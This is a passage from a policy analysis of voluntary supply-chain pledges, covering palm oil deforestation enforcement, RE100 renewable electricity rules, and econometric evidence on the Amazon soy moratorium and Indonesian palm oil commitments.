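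Outsiders do much of the monitoring. Large palm oil traders and refiners publish lists of the mills that supply them, so a campaigner who finds forest clearing near a mill can work out which companies may be buying its oil. Mighty Earth looks for new clearing in high-resolution satellite images and sends alerts to more than two dozen of the largest palm oil companies. According to Mongabay, traders have sometimes suspended the supplier within 48 hours.

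The company records the complaint in a grievance file. In the better systems, the public can see what action the company took and whether the case is still open. Chandra describes buyers that require a suspended supplier to adopt its own zero-deforestation commitment, and sometimes to repair the damage, before it can return. Unilever and the chocolate maker Hershey also keep "no-buy lists" of companies linked to forest clearing. Unilever's list can include companies that don't currently supply it.

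This system can act faster than an annual list, but it works only if someone can connect the cleared land to a mill and the mill to a buyer. Chandra assessed 51 companies and found that in 2020 only a third of those using their own mills could trace all the oil from those mills to plantations. Only 6% of those buying from outside suppliers could do the same for the oil they bought.

Some buyers have since reported much better results. Colgate-Palmolive said it traced 81% of its palm oil to plantations in 2024, and Danone reports 98% and publishes the plantations' coordinates. But a company that knows where its palm oil comes from still has to check what happened there. The investment research firm Sustainalytics looked at 17 large palm oil buyers and found that 65% did not regularly audit their direct or third-party suppliers.

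Companies far from the forest also tend to have the strictest policies. Chandra classed a policy as high-quality only if it met a minimum standard on every component, so a good complaints system couldn't make up for poor tracing. Buyers with such policies had supply chains reaching 62% of the forest at risk around Indonesian mills, compared with 23% for the companies that owned the mills. This means the company that has to enforce the policy is often a buyer that doesn't own the mill and may not know which farms supply it.

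### How fruit from cleared forest gets through

Smallholders who clear forest seldom sell directly to a mill. Independent farmers grow roughly 40% of Indonesia's palm oil, and many sell their fruit to a broker or village collector, who combines the harvests of several farms and delivers them together. The mill usually records the broker's name but often has little information about the farms. Even if nobody has lied, the buyer then lacks the evidence it needs to check whether the palm oil came from cleared forest.

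The mill then presses all the fruit together. In an invented example, a mill takes in 1,000 tonnes a day, 600 from its own estate and 400 from brokers, and 50 of the brokers' tonnes grew on newly cleared land. About 5% of the oil in every tanker leaving the mill will come from that land, and no test can tell it apart from the rest. A refinery has to accept all of the mill's oil or refuse all of it, including the oil from 950 tonnes of compliant fruit.

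Signatories could try to solve this by monitoring the forest around each mill, but fruit can travel a long way. Mills normally have to process it within about 24 hours of harvest, which still allows a journey of more than 100 kilometres. First Borneo Group has been clearing forest in some regions where it has no mill. Investigators traced one delivery from a concession linked to the group to a mill more than 350 kilometres away by road, and others to mills nearly 300 kilometres away. A signatory that monitored only the land near those mills would have missed the clearing. After campaigners showed them the evidence, some mills said they would stop buying from First Borneo.

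If a buyer suspends one company, the owner can keep selling to the buyer through another company that appears to be independent, even when the buyer knows exactly which plantation grew the fruit. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil requires its members to disclose the subsidiaries in their immediate corporate group, but disclosure of separate groups with the same ultimate owner has been less consistent. Many companies use the Roundtable's definition of a group in their own policies, so those policies have the same weakness.

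Campaigners' main example is the Fangiono family, Indonesian billionaires whom TheTreeMap, a forest-mapping organisation, has linked to a network of plantation companies. TheTreeMap attributed roughly 10,000 hectares of deforestation to that network in 2025, about a third of all palm oil deforestation in Indonesia that year. Nearly 70% of the network's clearing was in Papua, in the far east of the country. One of the companies, First Resources, is a certified member of the Roundtable. Campaigners complained in 2021 that it had not disclosed its relationships with the others. In 2025 the Roundtable's secretariat dismissed the complaint, ruling that First Resources had not broken the Roundtable's membership rules.

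The campaigners called the ruling a dangerous precedent. But the secretariat may have applied its rules correctly, in which case the problem is how the Roundtable defines a group. A buyer that wants to exclude every company under the same control would need its own, broader definition and would have to find out who the owners are.

Finally, most NDPE policies cover only palm oil, so a supplier can clear forest to plant sugarcane or coconut, or to sell timber, and still sell palm oil from its older plantations. Unilever and Hershey are stricter and also consider a supplier's other commodities. Phil Aikman, a campaign manager at Mighty Earth, told Mongabay that many other companies won't do this because their competitors haven't.

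Better tracing would fix only some of these problems. The EU's deforestation regulation, due to take effect at the end of 2026, will require importers to give coordinates for the land where their palm oil grew. This should make it harder to hide the origin of fruit sold through a broker or a distant mill. But coordinates for one plantation don't show what its owner is clearing elsewhere, or for which crop. Signatories would have to change the terms of the pledge to address that.

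### What counts under RE100

To join RE100, a company must normally use at least 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, though a smaller company can join if it is influential enough. New members should aim for 100% renewable electricity by 2040 at the latest, with interim targets of 70% by 2030 and 90% by 2035. Companies based in Asia, Africa or South America may be able to choose a date as late as 2050. Members also agree not to lobby for fossil fuels against renewable power.

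RE100 defines renewable use more narrowly than many companies do. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) rules out carbon offsets and nuclear power. It argues that corporate buyers can do little to get new nuclear plants built, which take a long time to build and depend on public subsidies. Members that use biomass or hydropower need some assurance that the source is sustainable, though RE100 doesn't require a particular certificate.

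A member also usually cannot count the renewable share of the ordinary grid supply, because another customer may have bought the certificates for that power. RE100 makes an exception for grids that are at least 95% renewable and have no certificate registry. In August 2025 only Paraguay, Uruguay and Ethiopia qualified. Costa Rica's grid is more than 99% renewable, but the country has a registry, so a member there still has to buy specifically renewable power.

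A member must also buy from the market in which it uses the power. It can't make up for coal-fired electricity in South Korea with certificates from China. RE100 is less strict about time and lets a member match its consumption over a whole year, so solar power generated at noon in June can cover a data centre's use on a winter night. RE100 doesn't require companies to match their consumption hour by hour, but it gives those that do extra credit in its annual table.

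RE100 also sets an age limit on power plants, which it consulted the public about between March and May 2022 (RE100, 2022). Purchased power now generally has to come from a plant that began operating, or underwent a major upgrade, within the past 15 years. The forest pledges' date limits work the other way, excluding land that growers cleared too recently. RE100's limit is meant to direct members' money towards newer plants, although buying from a ten-year-old wind farm doesn't by itself add any capacity.

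The exceptions are generous. RE100's reporting guidance (2026) exempts power that a company generates itself or buys from an installation on its own site. A company can also keep buying from an old plant if it was that plant's original customer, and contracts that began supplying power before 2024 can still count. Even without an exemption, old plants can supply up to 15% of a member's total electricity consumption.

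The 2026 guidance shows how these rules combine, using an imaginary company that operates in five countries. The company consumes 866,384 megawatt-hours and claims to have bought or generated 887,027 from renewable sources. RE100 divides the claim as follows.

| Part of the claim | Megawatt-hours | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that meet the age rule | 289,456 | Yes |
| The company's own generation | 41,897 | Yes |
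| Older contracts that RE100 still accepts | 90,100 | Yes |
| Other purchases from old plants, or plants of unknown age, up to the 15% allowance | 129,958 | Yes |
| The same kind of purchases above the allowance | 211,492 | No |
| Certificates from the wrong market | 95,000 | No |
| Purchases above the company's consumption in a market | 29,124 | No |

The parts that count add up to 551,411 megawatt-hours, so the company scores 64%. Without the age limit, it would have scored 88%. Most of the difference comes from one French supply contract for 331,450 megawatt-hours. The company did not report the age of the contract's plants, so RE100 treats them as old. Some of that power may well have come from new wind farms, but RE100 requires the company to prove it.

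The example also shows that the date of a contract can affect whether a purchase counts. The company uses certificates from a Norwegian dam built in 1961 for its German operations, and RE100 accepts most of them because the arrangement began in 2023. It uses certificates from another Norwegian dam, built in 1975, for its Irish operations. RE100 rejects all of those because the arrangement began in 2024, when a new definition of the European market applied. Neither purchase is likely to have affected how much renewable power Norway produced. Protecting existing contracts made the stricter rules easier for members to accept, but a company's score now partly reflects when it signed its contracts.

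Climate Group and CDP can revise the rules after public consultations. For instance, RE100 (2024) proposed changing how it treats plants that burn biomass together with coal, and required commenters to declare conflicts of interest. It will stop recognising power from these plants in members' 2027 reports. Members therefore promise to meet a standard that can become stricter after they join, which lets RE100 close loopholes.

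### What happens to RE100 members that fall behind

Members report each year through CDP's corporate questionnaire. They state how much electricity they used in each country and list their renewable purchases, with details such as the technology, the plant's age and when the contract started. In 2026 the portal opened in mid-June and closed in the last week of October. A company that submitted by 28 September could expect to hear about errors in time to correct them.

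RE100 requires an outside party to verify members' renewable use, but most companies can use the auditors who already check their greenhouse gas emissions. CDP then applies RE100's rules to what the company has disclosed. RE100 does not inspect the plants or the contracts.

RE100 recognises much less renewable electricity than its members claim. In Climate Group's May 2025 report, 19 of the 424 companies asked for data had not provided it. The others claimed that 53% of their electricity was renewable, but RE100 recognised only 42%. Seventy-eight companies claimed to have reached 100%, and RE100 accepted 32 of those claims. The 15-year limit had not yet affected these scores.

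Missing information explains much of this gap. Eight companies didn't break down their electricity use by country, so RE100 recognised none of their renewable purchases. Alphabet, Microsoft, Starbucks and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev accounted for most of the electricity involved. These companies may have bought renewable power, but according to the report, some very large buyers disclose too little to be assessed. Alphabet and Microsoft, two of the best-known data-centre owners, had joined a pledge and then did not disclose the data needed to check it. Other members have become more open. The share of credible purchases for which they gave the plant's age rose from 52% to 73% in a year.

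The main penalty is publicity. RE100 publishes each company's recognised percentage and a breakdown of the claims it rejected, including those with missing data (RE100, 2026). It used to print the company's own figure too, but stopped with its 2025 report. A member that withholds country data can therefore no longer point to a 100% figure in RE100's table. The member also needs RE100's approval for any claim of success it wants RE100 to support.

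RE100 is lenient with members that miss their targets. Its FAQs describe a shortfall as the market's failure, not the company's, if the market has no renewable power for sale. In a 2021 post, *What happens when members achieve (or don't achieve) 100%?*, RE100 managers Kimmins and Saduikyte expected many members to fall slightly short and accepted that some would need to revise their dates. They asked companies to be open about the obstacles and called 80% or 90% "still highly respectable". In Climate Group's 2025 report, eight companies had brought their target year forward and seven had pushed theirs back.

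RE100's joining criteria allow it to ask a company to withdraw if the company no longer meets the membership requirements. If it is unclear whether the company still meets them, an advisory committee considers the case and the company can defend itself. The criteria do not impose fines, and missing a target does not automatically end a membership.

Some leniency is reasonable, because RE100 wants companies in difficult markets to join and press governments to open those markets. A strict penalty would encourage companies not to join or to set distant targets. But the same leniency protects a company that could have bought renewable power and decided not to pay for it. To distinguish that company from one that had no renewable power to buy, outsiders need to know what was for sale in each country as well as the published scores.

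### Choices for a drafter

The writers of a new pledge have to decide whether signatories will share one system of checks or each run their own. The soy traders' shared list was cheap for each company, and every signatory turned away the same blocked farmers. Rausch and colleagues argue that separate systems would cost more and lead to uneven enforcement. They compare the moratorium with the Green Grains Protocol, an initiative by Brazilian federal prosecutors to reduce illegal sourcing in the soy trade. Under the protocol, each company monitors its own suppliers against a common standard and hires auditors to examine a sample of its purchases. A sample can easily miss a farm that would show up on a map of every field, and the auditor depends on the company for its fee.

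If each company checks its suppliers separately, a willing company can start at once. Wilmar's months of talks about an industry-wide palm oil agreement produced nothing, while Unilever and Hershey have been able to go further than their competitors would. A shared system can also lead to accusations that competitors have formed a cartel, as happened to the soy traders. RE100 is a compromise in which each company makes its own promise but an outside body defines the terms and scores everyone the same way. This is probably the best model when buyers can't agree on how fast to move. A shared list is harder for suppliers to evade if most buyers already accept the same rule.

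The drafter also has to decide how much of the evidence to make public. Public data let people with no stake in the trade find breaches, and much of palm oil's enforcement depends on them doing so. Without published mill lists, Mighty Earth could photograph cleared forest but would struggle to identify the buyers. But companies may regard their suppliers, prices or electricity use as commercially sensitive, and may refuse to join or may leave parts of the form blank. They could instead give the details to an independent checker that publishes only the results. RE100 does this in part. It publishes every member's score but withholds a member's mix of purchases if the member has kept its CDP response private. This arrangement works only if the checker can mark a company down for incomplete data.

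Public data from a government carry a different risk, because the government can restrict them. Brazil's agricultural lobby has advanced a bill to limit the use of satellite images in environmental enforcement. But a 2023 decree allows the environment ministry to publish a list of farms with no clearing since 2008, which Rausch and colleagues suggest could support a successor to the moratorium. A pledge that relies on public records should at least name a backup source.

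The hardest choice is whether a breach should disqualify the whole supplier or only the offending goods. The moratorium excluded entire properties, so by 2023 the 250,000 hectares of soy on newly cleared land had led signatories to refuse soy from an estimated 1.56 million hectares. Farmers who had cleared land legally found this especially unfair. A proposed reform would still have excluded the whole farm for illegal clearing, but only the crop from the cleared field for legal clearing.

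The narrower rule is hard to enforce because beans from different fields look the same. For example, a farm with 900 hectares of old fields and 100 hectares of newly cleared land, all yielding 3 tonnes per hectare, should sell only 2,700 tonnes to signatories. But if the farmer claims that the old fields yielded 3.33 tonnes per hectare, all 3,000 tonnes appear eligible, and a good harvest could plausibly explain the difference. The reform's supporters recognised this problem and proposed estimating each farm's eligible output from its yields, which would catch large frauds but probably not one of this size. Excluding the whole farm avoids the problem and gives the farmer much more to lose, since clearing 100 hectares puts the income from the other 900 at risk.

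A rule that covers only the goods makes more sense when a buyer can track them reliably and the supplier has many customers. RE100 can count a single megawatt-hour from a utility that also burns coal because the certificate identifies the plant that generated it. Palm oil has no such record once the fruit reaches the mill, so palm oil buyers have good reason to exclude the whole supplier. But they have to define "supplier" broadly enough to include other companies under the same control, and require sellers to disclose their ultimate owners before signing a contract.

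## Whether Amazon soy growers changed

Soy growers in the Brazilian Amazon almost stopped planting on newly cleared forest after the moratorium began. In the two years before it, nearly 30% of new soy fields replaced forest. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015) that this share had fallen to about 1% by 2014, even though growers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy by then. The moratorium did not cover the Cerrado, a region of savanna and woodland next to the Amazon, where 11% to 23% of each year's new soy fields replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013.

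The share in the Amazon stayed low for years. Rajão and colleagues put it at 4% of the 6 million hectares that growers added up to 2024, and note that it remained low under President Jair Bolsonaro, whose government relaxed environmental enforcement between 2019 and 2022. Total clearing in the Amazon rose by about 60% in those years (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988*). If public enforcement alone had been keeping soy out of the forest, growers should have resumed large-scale clearing for soy. The working group's two counts of ineligible soy imply that roughly 7% of the soy added between them broke the rule, up from about 2% before but still far below the old 30%.

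Still, the trend alone doesn't show what caused the change. Clearing in the Amazon was already falling when Greenpeace published its report, and it fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, from 27,800 square kilometres a year to 4,500. The government had launched a large plan against deforestation in 2004, two years before the pact. Crop prices dropped in the late 2000s, and *Naming and Shaming for Conservation* also cites the effect of the 2008 financial crisis on world demand for commodities. Each of these would have made clearing forest for soy less attractive even without the traders' pledge.

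Counting soy fields also misses forest that a soy farmer clears for something else. In Mato Grosso, the state that grows 85% of the Amazon's soy, Gibbs and colleagues found at least 627 soy farms that had illegally cleared forest during the pact. The traders had excluded only 115 farms, because the pact's rule applied only when a farmer planted soy on the cleared land. The researchers conclude that farmers were more likely to comply with the pact than with the Forest Code. That may be true, but the numbers would look the same if farmers had kept clearing forest and used the new land for cattle or corn. A better test has to measure all clearing, whatever the land was used for.

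### Three comparisons

Robert Heilmayr, an environmental economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led such a test with colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The pact began in 2006, covered only the Amazon biome (a natural region rather than a political one), and applied only to soy. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon*, the team used these features to compare clearing before and after the pact, in the Amazon and the Cerrado, and on land suited and unsuited to soy.

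The researchers laid a grid of points, two kilometres apart, over the frontier where most clearing happens, and used satellite land-cover maps to determine whether and when each point lost its forest between 2002 and 2016. The main analysis used 279,360 forested points in the Legal Amazon, an administrative area that includes the Amazon biome and part of the Cerrado. Several of the government's policies against deforestation applied throughout the Legal Amazon, but the moratorium covered only the biome, so points on either side of the biome's edge were subject to much the same government policies but different rules from soy buyers.

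Before the pact, land suited to soy lost 3.2% of its forest a year in the Amazon and 2.7% in the neighbouring Cerrado. Afterwards, the rates were 1.1% and about 1.3%. Clearing fell by 2.1 percentage points in the Amazon and about 1.4 in the Cerrado, and the difference of 0.7 points is a first estimate of the pact's effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in a group that was not. It removes the effect of anything that influenced both regions equally, such as a fall in the world soy price.

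It doesn't remove changes that affected only the Amazon. Federal inspectors, for example, may have concentrated on the rainforest and paid less attention to the savanna. So the team made the same comparison on land unsuited to soy, where the moratorium should have had little direct effect, and subtracted the result:

effect = (Δ Amazon, suited − Δ Cerrado, suited) − (Δ Amazon, unsuited − Δ Cerrado, unsuited)

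Δ is the change in the yearly clearing rate after the pact. The team estimated each part separately, with statistical controls, and then all the parts together.

| What the estimate compares, before and after the pact | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Amazon with Cerrado, on land suited to soy | −0.70 |
| Amazon with Cerrado, on land unsuited to soy | −0.13 |
| Suited with unsuited land, within the Amazon | −0.98 |
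| Suited with unsuited land, within the Cerrado | −0.42 |
| All three comparisons together | −0.66 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives −0.57, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives nearly the same result, −0.56. The −0.13 is small enough to be chance, as expected for land the pact wasn't supposed to affect. The −0.42 is not chance, and it means that clearing on the Cerrado's soy land also fell relative to other land there, even without a moratorium. Looking only inside the Amazon would therefore have put the pact's effect at 0.98 points instead of 0.66.

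The −0.66 comes from a single regression on all the points:

D = β₀ + β₁·Amazon + β₂·Suited + β₃·Amazon·Suited + β₄·Amazon·After + β₅·Suited·After + β₆·Amazon·Suited·After + controls + error

D is 1 if a point loses its forest in a given year and 0 if it doesn't. "Amazon" is 1 if the point is in the Amazon, "Suited" is 1 if soy would grow well there, and "After" is 1 if the year falls after the pact's adoption. Each is otherwise 0. β₄ measures what changed across the whole Amazon after 2006, and β₅ measures what changed on soy land in both regions. β₆ measures the extra change on soy land in the Amazon, which is the estimate of the pact's effect. The controls cover economic and physical conditions, lasting differences between municipalities, and anything that happened to a whole state in a particular year. For instance, if one state cracked down on clearing in 2009, the crackdown would affect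 β₆ only if it affected Amazon soy land more than the state's other land.

β₆ came out at −0.66 ± 0.32, where the margin is a 95% confidence interval. It differs from the hand calculation because the separate regressions fit the controls to part of the sample each time, while the joint one fits them to all of it. In the joint regression the Amazon-wide change on unsuited land shrinks from −0.13 to −0.02, so there is less to subtract. The gap is well inside the margin of error.

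All of this assumes that clearing rates would have moved in parallel without the moratorium. The researchers found no significant divergence in the years before 2006, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. The most likely problem is government enforcement. Officials probably gave the Amazon more attention than the Cerrado, and their penalties may have worked better on well-financed soy growers than on ranchers. If both are true, this analysis couldn't distinguish the effect of enforcement from that of the moratorium. The researchers tested for the effects of satellite policing, limits on rural credit and a federal blacklist of municipalities with heavy clearing, and still found an additional effect from the moratorium. Some doubt remains because enforcement is hard to measure, but only a fairly specific coincidence could produce the whole result.

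### How much forest the pact saved

Clearing averaged 1.1% a year with the pact. Without it, the rate would have been 0.66 percentage points higher, or about 1.76%, so the pact cut clearing by a little over a third. For the full calculation, the team added the effect back to each year's observed rate and tracked the remaining forest from 2006 to 2016. They estimated that the pact reduced clearing on soy-suited land in the Amazon by 35 ± 16%, or 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres.

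Estimates without a comparison group tend to be higher. DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026) reports that the Amazon Environmental Research Institute (IPAM), a Brazilian research organisation, credits the pact with a fall of around 70% in monitored areas. That is close to the total fall in Heilmayr's data, from 3.2% to 1.1%, much of which would probably have happened without the pact.

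The people who stopped clearing were often not soy growers. Growers added about 3 million hectares of soy in roughly the pact's first decade, and about 2% of this replaced forest. If the share had stayed at 30%, as before the pact, they would have cleared some 8,400 square kilometres more. This is a rough calculation, because growers might have expanded faster without the pact. But it accounts for less than half of the 18,000 square kilometres, so the rest must have been forest that someone else would have cleared.

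Land prices are a plausible explanation. A rancher or speculator on the frontier may clear forest, graze cattle for a few years and then sell or rent the land to a soy grower. The moratorium made such land much less useful to a grower, which lowered the return on clearing it. The traders may therefore have influenced people who had never sold them soy. Lisa Rausch, who worked on the study, told UC Santa Barbara that very few Amazon soy farmers had suitable forest they could still clear legally, and that the pact mainly discouraged clearing on other farms and on unregistered land.

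### Monitoring, property records and public policy

In a smaller sample of 102,246 points on land suited to soy, Heilmayr's team used gaps in the working group's monitoring and in the property registry to see which parts of the system mattered.

| Forest on soy-suited land | Change in clearing, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Registered, but not under the pact | −0.05 (no effect detected) |
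| Under the pact, neither monitored nor registered | −0.16 (no effect detected) |
| Under the pact and monitored | −1.14 |
| Under the pact and registered | −1.15 |
| Under the pact, monitored and registered | −1.53 |

The traders' pact had no detectable effect where there was neither a registry to identify farms nor monitoring of their fields. The registry also had no detectable effect by itself, presumably because registration had no consequences for a farmer unless a buyer or an official acted on the information. With the pact in place, either monitoring or registration alone achieved about three quarters of the effect of both together.

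Some of the gap between −0.16 and −1.53 could reflect the kinds of places and farmers involved. The working group chose to monitor the municipalities with the most soy, where the traders' threat mattered most, and farmers who wanted to sell to signatories had a reason to register.

Public policy did more than the pact to reduce clearing overall. On soy-suited land in the Amazon, the clearing rate fell by about 2.6 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, and the pact accounted for 0.66 points, a quarter of the decline. Earlier research had credited government policies with reducing deforestation by 54%, and *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* notes that many studies with comparison groups found evidence that policy and enforcement reduced deforestation between 2004 and 2012. Heilmayr's own estimate for the government's 2004 plan, a reduction of 0.46 ± 0.44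 points across the Legal Amazon, is less certain and barely distinguishable from zero. But it covers all kinds of land, including cattle country that soy traders could hardly influence.

The credit can't be divided neatly between the traders and the government. The traders relied on the government's satellite record and property registry, so part of the 0.66 points is due to public spending. A group of buyers in a country without such records could copy the pact's wording and see no change in clearing.

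### Where the clearing may have moved

Leakage would bias this study as well as harm the forest. If a grower who had planned to clear 100 hectares in the Amazon cleared 100 in the Cerrado instead, the pact would have saved no forest overall. But the comparison would show less clearing in the Amazon and more in the Cerrado, making the pact look more effective than if the grower had cleared nothing. Heilmayr's team therefore looked for displaced clearing in four places.

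On average along the whole border, clearing on soy-suited Cerrado land within 100 kilometres of the Amazon did not rise relative to land farther away. In Mato Grosso alone, however, the team found significant leakage, as an earlier study had, but a statistically insignificant decline along the rest of the border offset it in the average. Mato Grosso grows most of the Amazon's soy, so its result should count for more than it does in the average.

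The second concern was cattle, because soy growers who bought pasture could have pushed ranchers into the forest. Clearing for purposes other than soy did not increase in the Amazon after the pact and may have fallen slightly. Holly Gibbs, another of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that this was probably due in part to similar agreements in the cattle trade, which followed campaigns that began in 2008. If she is right, a pact on soy alone might have pushed more ranchers into the forest.

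The team also looked for growers who moved to parts of the Amazon that the working group didn't monitor, and for soy farmers who cleared their own land for other uses. It found no significant increase in either. The second result partly answers the concern raised by the 627 farms in Mato Grosso. Many soy farmers broke the Forest Code, but the pact doesn't seem to have made them clear more land for cattle or corn than they would have otherwise.

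These tests can detect leakage only if it is concentrated in particular places. If the pact raised soy prices a little everywhere, thousands of farmers in distant parts of Brazil or in other countries might each have cleared slightly more land, and comparing neighbouring regions would not detect that. Economists usually study this kind of effect with a model of the whole market.

*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) models the world economy as 11 regions, with Brazil further divided by biome. It simulates the years 2011 to 2016 twice. In one run, farmers could clear forest wherever it was profitable. In the other, they could not clear any in municipalities where the pact's signatories bought at least 75% of the exported soy. The restriction makes farmland scarcer, which raises rents and crop prices, so farmers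 elsewhere expand.

| Simulated effect of the moratorium, 2011–2016 | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Clearing avoided in the restricted municipalities | 409,000 |
| Extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil | about 215,000 |
| Extra clearing in other countries | about 13,000 |
| Net forest saved worldwide | about 180,000 |

In the model, 53% of the avoided clearing moved to other parts of Brazil, mostly to areas of the Amazon where signatories had a smaller share of the market. Only about 3% moved abroad, because China, the largest importer, buys from both Brazil and the United States, and American farmers can replace missing Brazilian soy by planting more on existing farmland.

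The model's 409,000 hectares is 82,000 a year, which is close to the low end of Heilmayr's range and less than half of his central estimate. If the central estimate is correct, leakage at the model's rate would reduce the worldwide saving from 18,000 square kilometres to about 8,000, which is still a considerable area. Villoria and colleagues found a positive net saving under every assumption they tried.

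The 53% is a model estimate that depends on assumptions about how readily farmers convert forest when prices rise, and on the 75% threshold. Nobody knows what share of the market signatories must hold before a farmer stops trying to sell ineligible soy, so Villoria and colleagues also tried 50% and any share above zero. The model also treats farmers just outside the restricted municipalities as free to clear forest. They might have worried that the working group would start monitoring them, and the satellite data showed no rise in clearing in the unmonitored Amazon. The true rate of leakage within Brazil is probably below 53%, but the evidence from Mato Grosso makes zero unlikely.

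Wider coverage would have helped modestly in the model. A rule covering every company that exports to the European Union would have applied to about half of Brazil's soy area, and leakage within the country would have been 43%. Cammelli, Carlson and Garrett estimate that clearing for soy in the Cerrado could have been 46% lower if companies had carried out their existing commitments there as effectively as in the Amazon. However, more than half of the Cerrado's forest suitable for soy was not covered by any commitment.

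### What farmers lost

Farmers' groups argued that the moratorium imposed heavy costs on producers, but Rausch and colleagues found no effect on average farm prices. They also calculated that in 2024 soy farmers had enough eligible land on their farms to expand the Amazon's soy area by nearly 20% without clearing anything.

But the farmers that traders blocked probably did lose money. According to Rajão and colleagues, these farmers often sold to cooperatives or smaller traders, usually at lower prices. Traders blocked only about 5% of the region's soy farms in the 2022/23 season, so an average price could easily hide these losses. The pact also needed such a penalty to work, since a blocked farmer who could still sell at full price would have had no reason to comply.

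### Forecasts of clearing without the pact

Most of the traders left the moratorium in early 2026. Rausch and colleagues estimate that ending it will cause 1.4 ± 0.67 million hectares of additional clearing over the next ten years. That is about 17% of the area cleared in the Brazilian Amazon over the past decade. They expect the additional clearing to release 745 ± 346 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly as much as Canada emits in a year.

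This estimate projects what would happen if the effect that Heilmayr's team found for 2006 to 2016 disappeared. Any error in the earlier study therefore carries over, and the estimate is not independent evidence that the pact worked. Rausch and Gibbs worked on both papers. The projection also leaves out recent changes such as the growth of the Amazon biofuel industry, which could increase demand for soy. But most of the departing companies still have public commitments to reduce deforestation, which may preserve some of the effect.

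The paper also has ties to the pact's defenders. One author works for WWF-Brazil and another for Greenpeace Brazil. Both organisations belonged to the Soy Working Group and filed arguments defending the pact at Brazil's Supreme Court, and WWF-Switzerland helped fund the research. These ties are a reason to treat the more quotable claims with care, such as the description of the moratorium as the most impactful voluntary supply-chain policy ever. They matter less for the main projection, which follows from an earlier estimate with public data and code. The price comparison is new and directly useful to the pact's defenders, so it would benefit most from a check by researchers with no connection to the dispute.

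Other forecasts vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A preliminary IPAM study, reported by DW, suggests that Amazon deforestation could be up to 30% higher by 2045. Eduardo Vanin, who analyses the soy market for the financial firm Marex, told DW that clearing would become easier but that he did not expect a dramatic spike. Rajão and colleagues warn that 13 million hectares are at risk. That figure covers all the native vegetation on farms that grow soy, and they do not predict that farmers will clear it all.

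Very little of that vegetation could be cleared legally. Rajão and colleagues count 835,000 legally clearable hectares on farms with more than one hectare of soy, while Rausch and colleagues count only about 60,000 on soy farms. The two teams probably define eligible land differently, but on either figure most clearing on soy farms would be illegal. The larger danger is to forest elsewhere. Private owners could still legally clear 9.1 million hectares of soy-suited forest, and the government has not yet assigned a use to up to 28.7 million hectares of public forest. How much of this forest is cleared will depend heavily on public enforcement.

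So far, enforcement seems to be outweighing the traders' departure. The Amazon lost 3,335 square kilometres of forest between August 2025 and July 2026, the least since records began in 1988, and Sá Pessoa links the decline to President Lula's revival of the 2004 plan. Clearing fell by 41.8% from the year before in the Amazon and by 23.8% in the Cerrado, according to *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica*, a release from Brazil's space research institute, INPE. Most traders left that year, yet clearing fell faster in the Amazon, which they had protected, than in the unprotected Cerrado.

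That doesn't refute the projection, because the pact still bound the traders for about half of those twelve months, and land is often used as pasture for some years before anyone plants soy on it. But the projected 1.4 million hectares is 1,400 square kilometres a year, about two fifths of the total area cleared in the latest year. An increase of that size should show up in satellite data within a few seasons, especially if it occurs on soy-suited land in the Amazon and not in the Cerrado.

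## Whether Indonesian palm oil growers changed

Indonesia's palm oil growers cut their forest clearing even more sharply than the Amazon's soy growers did, but those tied to companies with zero-deforestation commitments cut it no more than the others. Stigler and colleagues reported this in July 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. From 2018 to 2020, plantations supplying mills whose owners had a commitment lost about 0.5% of their remaining forest to palm oil each year, compared with about 7% before 2013. On plantations supplying other mills, the rate fell from about 7% to 0.6%.

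Growers mostly complied with the commitments. Only about 3% of the committed plantations cleared more than 1% a year. But the researchers detected no additional effect from the commitments, because growers whose mill owners had made no commitments behaved in almost the same way.

### Two groups of plantations

The researchers mapped 2,644 concessions but could connect only 56% of them to a mill. They then dropped those that had no forest in 2000 or had never lost forest to industrial palm oil. That left 328 concessions supplying committed mill owners and 164 supplying uncommitted ones to test.

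For each concession, the study measures the share of forest standing at the start of a year that industrial plantations replaced during that year. Like the soy study, it uses difference-in-differences. The main test compares 2001–2012 with 2018–2020, when all the committed companies were carrying out their promises. It leaves out the years in between, when companies were still tracing suppliers and setting up checks.

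| Concessions, by type of link | Forest cleared a year, 2001–2012 | Forest cleared a year, 2018–2020 | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner has a commitment (328) | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 |
| Mill owner has none (164) | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |
| Main buyer has a commitment (204) | 8.42% | 0.42% | −8.00 |
| Main buyer has none (27) | 9.56% | 1.06% | −8.50 |

*Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges*, UC Santa Barbara's press release about the study, gives the first two changes as 6.63% and 6.50%, which makes the decline look small. The figures are percentage points, and each group's clearing rate fell by more than 90%. One sentence in the paper swaps the two groups' figures, but its table and final estimate match the order shown here.

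The estimated effect of a mill owner's commitment is −0.12 points, with a standard error of 0.67 and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to +1.2. This test would probably not have detected an effect the size of the soy moratorium's, which was estimated at −0.66 points.

That doesn't make a large effect likely. The uncommitted plantations were clearing only 0.62% a year by then, so the commitments could have prevented little clearing unless the committed plantations would otherwise have cleared much faster than that. Committed concessions lost about 7,000 hectares over the three years. The central estimate implies that they would have lost very roughly 1,750 hectares more without the commitments.

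The comparison by main buyer is closer to the usual buyers' pledge, since most brands own no mills, but it is much weaker evidence. It has only 27 uncommitted concessions, and the two groups were already on different trends before the commitments. Refiners also changed mills so often that a concession's status in 2018 may not reflect who bought from it in 2015. The estimate of +0.49 points is slightly in the wrong direction, but with a standard error of 1.44 it is too imprecise to show much. The study's more reliable result is therefore about companies that own mills, and it does not show how much a buyer can achieve without owning one.

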